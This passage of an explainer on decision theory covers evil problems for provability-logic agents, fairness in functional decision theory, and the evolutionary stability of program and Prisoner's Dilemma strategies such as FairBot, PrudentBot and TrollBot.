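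3. T's action on this problem is the solution of A ↔ T(¬(A ↔ B)). Try A = B. The part inside T becomes ¬(B ↔ B), which is ⊥, and the equation becomes B ↔ T(⊥). That is true by step 1, so B is the solution.
4. T therefore takes the action that earns the worse outcome. An agent that always takes the other action gets the better one.

The post calls this T's "evil" problem. With more actions and outcomes, the problem gives the second-best outcome for the action T chooses and the best outcome for every other action.

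T can't complain that the problem rewards or punishes it for being T. A problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. It is *provably* extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

The evil problem meets this condition because the agent's action appears in its formula only outside boxes. B is the same formula for every player. T still loses because it takes the one action that earns less.

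The condition excludes some problems, such as the two universes in the previous section, where the outcome depended on what PA could prove about the agent. An agent that simply takes action 1 and an agent that takes action 1 if PA is consistent both take action 1, but PA can prove this only about the first.

### An agent that loses to a stronger copy of itself

Modal UDT is Slepnev's provability-logic version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of TDT. For each outcome, from best to worst, it checks the actions in order and takes the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes action 1.

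We can use levels to compare two versions of modal UDT on the evil problem for the version that searches in PA:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Settles on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Searches in PA** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | action 1 | worse |
| **Searches in PA+1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | action 2 | better |

At level 0 every boxed statement holds, so the PA version's first search succeeds and it takes action 1. It doesn't get the better outcome, so at level 1 that search fails. The search for a proof that action 2 leads to the better outcome then succeeds, because the agent hasn't taken action 2 at any lower level, which makes the conditional true by default. By level 2 it has taken both actions without getting the better outcome, so it falls back on action 1, the first action that provably leads to the worse outcome.

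The PA+1 version ignores level 0. At level 1 it takes action 1 while the PA version takes action 2, so it gets the better outcome and takes action 1 again at level 2. At level 2 the PA version also takes action 1, which rules out action 1 as a way to the better outcome. From level 3 on, the PA+1 version takes action 2, which differs from the PA version's action, so it gets the better outcome.

The same calculation shows that, for any m and n, the PA+m version gets the better outcome on the evil problem for the PA+n version exactly when m > n. The PA+n version takes action 2 only at level n+1. A version with m ≤ n also takes action 2 at that level, so it gets the worse outcome there, no longer has its proof, and returns to action 1.

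### Every problem has a winner, but not the same one

There is also a positive result. For every provably extensional problem, some true axiom φ makes modal UDT optimal when added to PA, meaning that the agent gets the best outcome that any agent could get on that problem. The proof goes like this:

1. In a provably extensional problem, each action *i* leads to a fixed outcome f(i). Let φ list these facts: an agent that simply takes action 1 gets f(1), and so on. Every item on the list is true, so PA+φ proves only truths.
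2. Let *i\** be the first action that leads to the best available outcome. Because the problem is provably extensional, PA+φ proves that if the agent takes *i\**, it gets that outcome.
3. Suppose the agent's search stopped before reaching this proof, at some other action and outcome. The agent would take that action and, since PA+φ proves only truths, it would really get that outcome. The outcome would have to be either better than the best available or equally good from an earlier action. Both are impossible.

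Listing the payoffs in φ practically gives the agent the answer. But the agent doesn't need a separate list for each problem, because for any provably extensional problem, PA+n proves its φ once n is large enough. A single version of modal UDT is therefore optimal on every provably extensional problem whose payoffs its own theory can prove. Kenny Easwaran, Nate Soares and a coauthor had earlier proved a similar result for searches with a limit on proof length.

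The order of the quantifiers matters here:

- For every provably extensional problem, there is a version of modal UDT that is optimal on it. This is true.
- There is a version of modal UDT that is optimal on every provably extensional problem. This is false, because each version fails on its own evil problem.

Strengthening the theory solves the old evil problem, but it also produces a new agent with a new evil problem.

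If the problem isn't extensional, modal UDT can go wrong even when the best action looks obvious. Suppose action 2 always leads to the second best of three outcomes. Action 1 leads to the best, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. An agent that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome, but the PA version of modal UDT takes action 2 at every level except 0. At level 0 it takes action 1, but every boxed statement holds there, so the outcome is the worst. PA can therefore prove that action 1 leads to the worst outcome for this agent, so the agent avoids it. The PA+1 version ignores level 0, takes action 1 and gets the best outcome, but it fails if the problem also uses PA+1.

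### Tossing a coin, or looking at the rival's answer

One way to escape a predictor is to choose at random. The LessWrong post that introduced the simulation problem counters this strategy with a problem in which the player may take only one of ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1 million. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put the money in the box that this agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box in a tie.

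Among ten boxes, the least likely choice has a probability of at most 10%, so a TDT agent can't have more than a 10% chance of winning. It reaches 10% by choosing each box with equal probability. But then all ten boxes tie for least likely, the money is in Box 1, and any other agent can work this out and take it. The same method makes an evil problem with three or more actions work against any theory that randomises. With k actions, the theory wins at most 1/k of the time.

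The rival does better than an agent that chooses evenly because of the tie-breaking rule. One commenter pointed out that Omega could break ties unpredictably. An agent that chose evenly would then still win 10% of the time, but no rival could do better.

Another reply is that a rival needs more computation than T to work out how to beat T on T's evil problem, because it must first work out what T does. A commenter on the formal version therefore proposed a weaker standard, under which a good theory that has access to a rival's output should do at least as well as the rival on every extensional problem. With that access, T could copy the rival on the original evil problem.

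A follow-up comment showed that this standard fails too, because Omega can simulate the better-informed agent. Suppose Box B contains $1 million if and only if a UDT agent takes only Box B *after being told that a CDT agent takes both*. A UDT agent that knows what the CDT agent does still has to leave Box A behind for Box B to be full. It gets $1 million, and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000.

### Skalse's two boxes

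*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a version that needs neither provability logic nor a prediction of the player. Let XDT be any decision theory. The player may take one of two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and it is empty if XDT permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise. The player knows all this.

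| XDT permits taking | Opaque box contains | A follower of XDT gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the transparent box** | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| **Only the opaque box** | nothing | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Either box** | nothing | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

In the last case, a follower of XDT might happen to take the transparent box and do as well as anyone, but following XDT doesn't guarantee it. If we add a rule to XDT that settles the choice, we get a new theory with its own version of the problem. If a theory's advice depends on the player's prior beliefs, the rule for filling the opaque box can depend on those beliefs too.

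The first of three responses Skalse considers is that the problem is unfair. But the boxes can be set up without knowing which theory the player follows, and a winning choice is available to every player. Defenders of CDT often say that CDT agents look bad in Newcomb's problem only because they are given worse options, but here all players have the same options.

The second response is that followers of XDT and its rival face different problems. If they know which theory they follow, they have different beliefs about how their actions relate to the contents of the box, so their situations are epistemically different even though they are physically the same. This response would block the counterexample, but it would also block some familiar comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where CDT and EDT agents who know their own theories also have different beliefs about Box B.

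According to the third response, the rival gets more money, but XDT still gives the right advice. If XDT recommended the opaque box, its followers would get nothing, so recommending the transparent box is the best it can do. The same argument applies to evil problems. Replacing T with another agent improves the outcome, but if T itself had acted differently, B would have been different too, and T would still have earned the worse outcome. The difficulty is that the rival isn't making a mistake by taking the opaque box, so what is rational would depend on which theory one already follows. Skalse suspects that this position amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems after all.

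In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) accept that no theory can get the highest possible payoff in every situation. They consider it a more serious fault if a theory leads an agent to lose money when the agent could have walked away. In their example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing $3, so buying it loses 25 cents on average.

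A CDT agent buys a box anyway. It treats the contents as fixed, and whatever it believes about the prediction, it must give at least one box a 50% or greater chance of containing $3. That makes the box worth at least $1.50 to the agent. An EDT agent declines and loses nothing. If the buyer might toss a coin to decide, the seller can watch for this and empty both boxes if it happens. A theory can avoid this kind of loss and still fail on its own evil problem, where it misses a gain but doesn't accept a loss it could have refused.

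### Turing machines and reinforcement learners

Economists had found the same pattern in games between Turing machines. Anderlini showed in 1990 that when machines receive all the relevant information about a game before they play, no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. This holds even if the opponents are limited to machines that optimise in the economic sense. Anderlini attributes this to the fact that no machine can always decide whether another player is rational.

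Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, considers players whose algorithms are common knowledge. If their opponents also use rational algorithms, these players can act rationally on a natural class of solvable games, and the result is a Nash equilibrium. They can also act rationally on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them. The result about modal UDT has the same order of quantifiers.

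These results show that no procedure is best everywhere, and a related result about learning agents shows that none can be ruled out as inferior. AIXI is an idealised learning agent that gives a prior weight to every computable environment and chooses the policy with the highest weighted average reward. A policy is a rule that picks the next action given everything that has happened so far. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy weakly dominates it, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) proved that policies chosen in AIXI's way are Pareto optimal, and regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

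Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that every policy meets the condition. Suppose some policy ρ weakly dominated a policy π. Then there is a history after which the two first act differently. An environment can reproduce this history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π would do, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment π earns more than ρ, so ρ doesn't dominate π. The environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program needs to store only a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddies" of π. They proved the theorem for deterministic policies, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states it for all policies.

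So the dominance ordering is as empty here as it is among modal agents. But a buddy environment rewards an agent only for what it does in that environment, without simulating anyone. It prevents dominance because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, whereas a player facing an evil problem knows all the rules.

AIXI can still rank policies by weighted average reward, but the ranking depends heavily on the weights. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives every computable environment some weight, but puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy and gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. With this prior, AIXI follows the chosen policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. For instance, it could keep following a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly,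 which is worse than guessing. The weights can also make doing nothing almost the best policy.

### What fairness excludes

*Fair problem class*, an explainer from Arbital, calls a class of problems fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, and not directly on their algorithms. For example, a problem that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair, but it would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to agents that chose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet.

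This definition excludes Discrimination and ServantOfX, but not evil problems or Skalse's boxes. The judge J+ cooperates with agents that provably cooperate with CooperateBot. If an agent's policy includes its moves in all its matches, the definition allows judges such as J+, because they respond to part of that policy. If each match is a separate problem, the definition excludes them, because they make the payoff in one match depend on behaviour in another.

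Yudkowsky and Soares choose the narrower reading in their paper on functional decision theory (FDT). An agent following FDT considers what would happen if its decision function produced each possible output, and chooses the output with the best result. It takes only Box B in Newcomb's problem. They call a dilemma fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour "in the dilemma at hand" (quoted in Wolfgang Schwarz, *On Functional Decision Theory*), so J+ is not fair by their definition.

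Requiring problems to be extensional would exclude judges such as J+, but it would also exclude FairBot, the opponent that modal agents were designed to cooperate with. CooperateBot and M, the agent that cooperates with everyone if PA is consistent, both cooperate with FairBot. PA can prove this only of CooperateBot, so FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against M, which means FairBot isn't extensional.

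### Does fairness rescue functional decision theory?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT performs at least as well as CDT and EDT in all fair dilemmas where the agent's beliefs are accurate. The simulation problem is a counterexample. Omega simulates an FDT agent, which takes only Box B, so Omega fills Box B for every player. An FDT player also takes only Box B, so a CDT player who takes both boxes finishes $1,000 ahead. The problem is fair because the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes.

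Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, objects that the definition of fairness isn't neutral. A defender of EDT can read "depends on" as evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT will often do better than FDT. A defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem itself is unfair, because the result depends partly on what is already in Box B, which the player can't control. Schwarz grants that on one reading FDT agents earn more over the long run in many fair problems, but considers that reading tailored to FDT.

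Schwarz also questions how to measure success. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the player sees $1 million in Box B. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, while an FDT agent takes only Box B and gets $1 million. A commenter replied that a perfect predictor would never have filled Box B for a CDT agent, so the comparison involves an impossible situation. If the predictor is very good but imperfect, the situation is possible but rare, and FDT agents still get more money on average. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind. He would compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how agents came to face them, but admitted he couldn't prove that this was the better test.

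The same disagreement came up again on LessWrong in 2026, when a philosophy blogger argued that FDT agents don't always get the most utility. One of the examples, Newcomb's Revenge, works much like a judge. A predictor called Omicron offers the player $1,000 to take or leave, and adds $1 million if the player would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The blogger conceded that such examples may seem unfair, but argued that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way because it also ties the money to the player's judgment in a decision problem.

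*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that an FDT agent that knows the whole set-up, including that it might be inside Omicron's simulation, takes the extra $1,000 in both places and gets $1,001,000. FDT does badly only if Omicron deceives the simulated agent about which problem it faces. And if deception is allowed, someone can build the opposite problem, Newcomb's Apology, which rewards taking one box in the simulation. Problems that pay agents simply for their decision theory also come in opposite pairs:

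| Problem | FDT gets | CDT gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| **Revenge, with deception** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Apology, with deception** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| **Pays only CDT agents** | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| **Pays only FDT agents** | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If both problems in each pair have equal weight, their effects cancel, and only Newcomb's problem separates the two theories.

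In the simulation problem, the leads don't cancel in this way. CDT finishes $1,000 ahead when Omega simulates an FDT agent, and the two theories tie when Omega simulates a CDT agent. CDT's lead is small compared with FDT's lead of $999,000 in Newcomb's problem, but the amounts are arbitrary. If Box A holds $999,000 in both problems, FDT leads by only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, and CDT leads by $999,000 when Omega simulates an FDT agent.

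Another LessWrong post challenges the idea of fairness with a game in which an agent can face another agent that uses the same theory. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the total is $10 or less, both get what they named, and otherwise neither gets anything. Suppose an agent using theory X always names $1 when it faces a rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock then gets $9, but two X agents can't average more than $5 each against one another. If an X agent doesn't always name $1 against the rock, it does worse against the rock than an agent that does.

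A defender answered that the example is unfair because X gives in to a natural rock but not to an agent that turned itself into one. X's response therefore depends on how its opponent came to name $9, not only on the number. The author replied that, by this standard, playing against X would not be a fair problem. A theory could then be best on all fair problems without being the best choice against other agents that use it.

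In the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reader asked why a simulated agent should know that it might be part of a different problem. The reply described a small Newcomb's problem, with $1 in one box and up to $1,000 in the other, alongside a version of Newcomb's Revenge with up to $1 billion at stake. An FDT agent that might be in either problem would take both boxes in the small one, because the same choice could earn it $1 billion in Newcomb's Revenge. The correct answer to the small problem therefore depends on which other problems the agent might be facing and how much weight each one has.

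## Whether opponents that judge conduct toward others occur and last

If programs like TrollBot never turn up in practice, a player can ignore them and submit PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues lean toward ignoring them. They expect players to meet opponents that act without predicting anyone, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and opponents that act on sensible predictions, such as FairBot and PrudentBot, but not a naturally occurring TrollBot, or a JustBot, the program that imitates FairBot. They wonder whether this reasoning has an elegant formal version, and one of them said on LessWrong that the group had looked for one for a while and found nothing satisfactory.

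### TrollBot in a population that reproduces

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, a reader suggested that if programs reproduced in proportion to their scores, TrollBots would dwindle to a negligible share from almost any diverse starting population. One could track every program's share over time, find the points where the shares stop changing, and disregard programs that survive only at unstable points.

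A small example bears this out. TrollBot scores 2 against CooperateBot and 1 against DefectBot, FairBot, PrudentBot and its own copies. DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot each do at least as well against all five programs and better against at least one, so within this field all three weakly dominate TrollBot. Let the five programs start with equal shares, and multiply each program's share by its average score to get its relative share of the next generation:

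| | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 20% | 16.7% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| **DefectBot** | 20% | 19.4% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| **FairBot** | 20% | 22.2% | 34.9% | 40.1% |
| **PrudentBot** | 20% | 25.0% | 50.3% | 59.3% |
| **TrollBot** | 20% | 16.7% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

Other starting shares lead to the same result for TrollBot. In every generation PrudentBot outscores it by the combined share of CooperateBots, FairBots and PrudentBots, so the number of TrollBots per PrudentBot falls towards zero.

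The choice of programs matters more. If the population starts with only CooperateBot, DefectBot and TrollBot, in equal shares, the DefectBots wipe out the CooperateBots. After that, DefectBot and TrollBot both score 1 in every match, so TrollBot keeps about 23% of the population indefinitely. TrollBot therefore doesn't meet another reader's proposed definition of a troll, which is a program that can't survive on its own or alongside just CooperateBots and DefectBots.

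TrollBot can even spread if other judges are common. Suppose everyone in a population is J+, a program that cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with CooperateBot. J+ programs score 2 against each other. A DefectBot or a PrudentBot scores only 1 against them, but a TrollBot scores 3, because it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against J+. TrollBots therefore take over, and then score 1 against each other. A CooperateBot does better than that, because TrollBots cooperate with it, so CooperateBots replace the TrollBots. The population argument therefore shows that TrollBot dies out among programs like FairBot and PrudentBot, but not that it could never arise.

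The argument doesn't apply to JustBot, which behaves exactly like FairBot and so reproduces just as fast among modal agents. If JustBots are rare, it's because nobody has much reason to write one.

### Drift among FairBots

A different reader doubted that FairBots would last. In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot also scores 2 in every match, so CooperateBots can accumulate by chance, which biologists call drift. Once there are enough CooperateBots to exploit, DefectBots spread, and the reader expected everybody to end up defecting. The reader thought PrudentBots wouldn't prevent this, because they can mutate into FairBots and because they fail to punish most kinds of exploitable program.

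DefectBots can invade a population of FairBots and CooperateBots when more than half are CooperateBots. If a fraction *c* are CooperateBots and nearly all the rest are FairBots, a rare DefectBot averages 1 + 2*c* while the others average 2. But as DefectBots spread, they deplete the CooperateBots, and FairBots outscore DefectBots whenever there are more FairBots than CooperateBots. FairBots therefore recover unless chance has eliminated all of them. Even universal defection need not last, because FairBots can invade a population made up entirely of DefectBots. A FairBot scores 1 against a DefectBot, just as another DefectBot would, and 2 against a fellow FairBot.

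In a population of 90% FairBots and 10% PrudentBots, a CooperateBot averages 1.8 while everyone else averages 2, so CooperateBots can't build up until the PrudentBots are gone. PrudentBots don't keep out JustBots, though, because JustBots also score 2 among them and can drift in freely. R, the program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, can then exploit the JustBots.

A population of CliqueBots is stable because a mutant scores at most 1 against them, so it can't spread from small numbers. FairBot can't be stable in this sense, because a reworded FairBot does exactly as well as the original.

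### Repeated games have no best strategy either

Researchers have studied these questions much more thoroughly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the same two players meet many times. The players can react to each other's past moves but can't read each other's code.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) proves that no strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is best against every strategy the other player might use, provided that *w*, the weight of the next round relative to the current one, is high enough. This weight is below 1 because players may care less about later payoffs and may not meet again.

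The proof uses two opponents. Against a player who always defects, the best reply is to defect from the first move. The other opponent uses *permanent retaliation*: it cooperates until you defect, and then it defects forever. Cooperating throughout against this player earns

2 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2/(1 − *w*),

while defecting from the start earns 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is worth more if

*w* > (T − R)/(T − P) = (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

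At *w* = 0.9, for example, cooperating earns 20 points and defecting earns 12. A strategy makes its first move before it has seen anything of its opponent, so it can't open correctly against both.

Some opponents reward cooperation in the first round even more. One such opponent cooperates forever if you cooperate in the first round, and otherwise defects from the second round on. Cooperating once and then always defecting earns you 3 points in every later round, which beats defecting from the start whenever *w* is above 1/3. Below 1/3, no later reward can make up for the point you lose by cooperating, so always defecting is best against every opponent.

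Permanent retaliation plays the same role in this proof as TrollBot does among programs. Defecting is the right move against a constant defector, but it lowers a player's score against a permanent retaliator. Unlike TrollBot, a permanent retaliator reacts only to how its opponent treats it. Axelrod assumes that players know only their history with each other, so a player can't gain a reputation from how it treats third parties.

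### Twins and third strategies

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, small groups using any other strategy do worse. Axelrod had argued that reciprocal cooperation was stable in roughly this sense. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) replied in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, meets this definition.

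Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, illustrates their argument with three strategies:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move.
- Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row.
- Suspicious tit-for-tat defects first and then copies.

Tit-for-tat and tit-for-two-tats always cooperate with each other and with themselves, so neither has an advantage until another strategy appears. If mutation keeps producing a few suspicious players, tit-for-tat defects in response to their opening defection, and the two players then take turns defecting, which gives tit-for-tat 0, 3, 0, 3, .... Tit-for-two-tats keeps cooperating after the first defection and gets 0, 2, 2, 2, .... With the payoffs used here, tit-for-two-tats earns more whenever *w* is above 1/2. At *w* = 0.9 it gets 18 points from a suspicious player, while tit-for-tat gets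 about 14.2, so tit-for-two-tats spreads.

This is close to the judge argument, because two strategies look the same until a third player treats them differently. Every pure strategy has such a twin. Some sequences of moves never come up when a pure strategy plays its own copy, and the twin can differ only in how it responds to those. According to Brembs, Lorberbaum extended the result in 1994 to strategies that randomise.

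But the argument assumes that players never make mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that if players always have some chance of error, a pure strategy can be stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes make every sequence happen eventually, so a twin strategy that would respond differently to one of them will at some point do so. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* also questions whether the impossibility is more than a technicality.

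Among players who make no mistakes, the instability produces cycles. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations of finite automata. An automaton is a list of states, each specifying a move and which state to go to after each possible move by the opponent. In typical runs, 512 or 1,024 automata were paired at random each generation, and after every round there was a 75% chance of another round. Automata left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The possible payoffs in a round were 4, 3, 1 and 0, instead of the 3, 2, 1 and 0 used in this game. About one in 10,000 offspring mutated by gaining or losing a state, or by changing a move or a transition. The number of states had no upper limit.

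Rare mutants come and go all the time, so García and van Veelen needed a way to recognise a real takeover. They described each population by the smallest set of strategies that made up 90% of it. When a single strategy made up that much, they calculated the best reply to it to check whether it was a Nash equilibrium. Large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria, but they kept moving from one to another, and cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed.

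A population usually leaves an equilibrium in two steps. Among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators can multiply by drift, and unconditional defectors can invade once those cooperators make up a third of the population, given this game's payoffs and a 75% chance of another round. Cooperation can return in a similar way. Suspicious tit-for-tat drifts in among the defectors, and then a strategy that cooperates twice before it starts copying its opponent can take over. García and van Veelen report that such indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. They argue that cleverer strategies wouldn't stop the cycles, and that the kinds of mutation available matter more for the level of cooperation.

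The first route is the one the LessWrong reader described for FairBots. FairBots withstand it slightly better than tit-for-tat does, because a defector can exploit tit-for-tat once but can't exploit FairBot at all. DefectBots therefore need CooperateBots to make up half the population, rather than the third that defectors need against tit-for-tat.

### Reputation

Tit-for-tat can't punish a defector until they meet again. A player who expects to meet a partner only briefly might do better by finding out how that partner has treated others. Brembs describes one such strategy, *observer tit-for-tat*, which Pollock and Dugatkin studied in 1992. A player using it plays tit-for-tat, but opens with defection against anyone they have seen defect against someone else. It does better than ordinary tit-for-tat only when *w*, the probability of meeting again, is fairly small and defectors are common.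 If partners are likely to meet again, players can punish defectors themselves and gain little from watching them with others.

Observer tit-for-tat uses a player's conduct toward others as evidence, since someone who has just cheated a neighbour may well cheat you. Similarly, PrudentBot checks how its opponent plays against DefectBot to test whether the opponent's cooperation is conditional. TrollBot ignores how its opponent will treat it, so it does not use conduct toward others as evidence of this.

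Biologists use the term *indirect reciprocity* for help that depends on how the recipient has treated others. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* explains that people in a large population can't remember every past dealing and may misread what a partner did, so they rely on how the partner treated others. In the simplest version, Nowak and Sigmund's *image scoring*, everyone has a public score that rises by one point for each act of help and falls by one for each refusal. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, people help only those with a positive score.

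Image scoring partly resembles TrollBot, because it lowers a person's score for refusing to help a defector. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* identifies this as image scoring's main weakness, since people must either damage their own reputation or help defectors, which removes the incentive to cooperate. In models, this produces another cycle, with defection as likely as cooperation. The proposed remedy is a rule called *standing*, which lets people defect against a defector without harming their reputation.

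We can apply both rules to the four basic programs by letting each play CooperateBot once and DefectBot once. For standing, assume that CooperateBot is in good standing and DefectBot is not:

| | Move against CooperateBot | Move against DefectBot | Image score | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C | C | +2 | good |
| **FairBot** | C | D | 0 | good |
| **PrudentBot** | D | D | −2 | bad |
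| **DefectBot** | D | D | −2 | bad |

Under image scoring, only CooperateBot deserves help. Under standing, which excuses justified defection, FairBot also deserves help because its only defection was against a defector. PrudentBot doesn't deserve help under either rule, because it also defected against CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. Standing therefore drops the part of image scoring that resembles TrollBot but keeps the part that resembles J+.

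A judge could reasonably decline to penalize PrudentBot for defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues compared CooperateBot to a cold virus, and people don't think worse of someone for fighting off a cold. The judgment depends on whether the judge treats CooperateBot as someone who can be wronged.

### What people do

Wedekind and Milinski tested whether people reward a good record. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* reports that 80 Swiss students played in groups of ten under pseudonyms. In each of six rounds, every student was once a donor and once a receiver, with partners drawn at random. A donor could give up 2 francs so that the receiver got 4, the same ratio of cost to benefit as in the payoffs used here. The experimenters told the students that direct reciprocity was impossible, so a donor couldn't expect the receiver to repay a gift or punish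 a refusal later. Before choosing, the donor saw all the receiver's earlier decisions to give or refuse.

*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports that people in experiments favour those who have been generous to others, even though image scoring is unstable in theory. It suggests that people may be using standing instead. A list of past decisions to give or refuse doesn't distinguish between the two rules, because it doesn't show whether the people refused had been generous themselves. A donor would have to remember that from earlier rounds.

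Scoring works less well in groups. Earlier experiments had found that scores could sustain cooperation between pairs, but when Duca and Nax (2018), in *Groups and scores*, tested several scoring rules in a laboratory Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two players, cooperation declined steadily under every rule. Nax, Perc and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions*, point out another difficulty: outside the laboratory, people often learn only how a group behaved, so they can't give its members individual scores.

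Programs that read each other's source code don't have this problem. They play in pairs, but each can work out how its opponent would treat any third party, including one it has never met. In that respect, conditions are better for programs that judge conduct toward others than for people who do.

### A judge that can hold its ground

J+ rewards decent treatment of CooperateBot but doesn't protect itself, which is how TrollBot exploits it. Under a standing rule, someone who defected against a judge in good standing would lose their own. We can build this into a modal agent. Let K cooperate with V if PA proves that V cooperates with both K and CooperateBot:

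K(V) ↔ □(V(K) ∧ V(CB)).

K is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will too. It cooperates with CooperateBot, with FairBot and, by Löb's theorem, with copies of itself. It defects against DefectBot and TrollBot, which defect against it. It also defects against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PrudentBot defects in return, and both get a payoff of 1.

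K and PrudentBot each score 2 against their own kind and 1 against each other, so in a population of just these two, the more numerous one grows. CooperateBots help PrudentBot, which gets 3 from each of them while K gets 2. With CooperateBots present, K outscores PrudentBot only if there are more K programs than PrudentBots and CooperateBots combined.

K can eventually be displaced. FairBots and CooperateBots also score 2 among K programs, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once CooperateBots outnumber K programs, a PrudentBot averages more than 2 and can invade. García and van Veelen observed the same kind of two-step invasion in their simulations. K is no more fragile than the cooperative strategies they simulated, and it doesn't harm itself as TrollBot does. Barasz and colleagues' good reasons for dismissing TrollBot don't apply to every judge that penalises PrudentBot.

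It is harder to say whether anyone would submit K, and experiments on people are weak evidence. Barasz and colleagues warn against applying their theorems to human beings, whose ability to read each other is only remotely like access to source code, and they don't consider the application to governments or companies straightforward either. The same difference makes it hard to infer how programs will behave from how students do. The experiments do show that people commonly like to judge strangers by their conduct toward others, and programmers who share this preference might write it into their programs. A reader on LessWrong went further, arguing that many people regard certain strategies as unfair for cultural or biological reasons that look arbitrary from outside, and that a group of unfamiliar intelligences might likewise punish strategies for no reason an outsider could see. The reader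 concluded that the chance of meeting such opponents has to be determined by observation rather than philosophy.

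## Choosing a procedure when none is best everywhere

If observation has to settle how common judges are, a player with an estimate can use it to look for an agent that does best on average, rather than one that does best against every opponent. Any criterion that might replace dominance requires some information about the opponents, which dominance did not, and most of these criteria still leave several agents to choose from.

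### Averaging over likely opponents

Suppose the opponent is CooperateBot with probability *c*, J+ with probability *q* and J− with probability *r*, and that PrudentBot and FairBot score the same against everything else. With probabilities in place of numbers of programs, the earlier formula for PrudentBot's lead becomes

*c* − *q* + 2*r*,

so PrudentBot does better exactly when *c* + 2*r* exceeds *q*. Modest changes in the estimates can reverse the answer:

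| | *c* | *q* | *r* | PrudentBot's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBots more common than J+** | 10% | 4% | 1% | +0.08 |
| **J+ more common than CooperateBots** | 2% | 6% | 1% | −0.02 |

A player with no idea which judge is more common might set *q* equal to *r*. PrudentBot's lead is then *c* + *q*, which is never negative. The two judges' effects on the lead don't cancel because FairBot cooperates with J+ and gets only 2 from it, while PrudentBot gets 3 from J−. This is a decent argument for PrudentBot, but it depends on pairing J+ with J− rather than another judge.

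Opponents can't all be equally likely, because there are infinitely many modal agents and equal weights can't add up to 1. A common substitute is to weight opponents by simplicity, halving an opponent's weight for each extra bit in its description. J+'s formula mentions CooperateBot. If J+'s description has to spell CooperateBot out, it is longer than CooperateBot's own description, so *c* exceeds *q* and PrudentBot does better.

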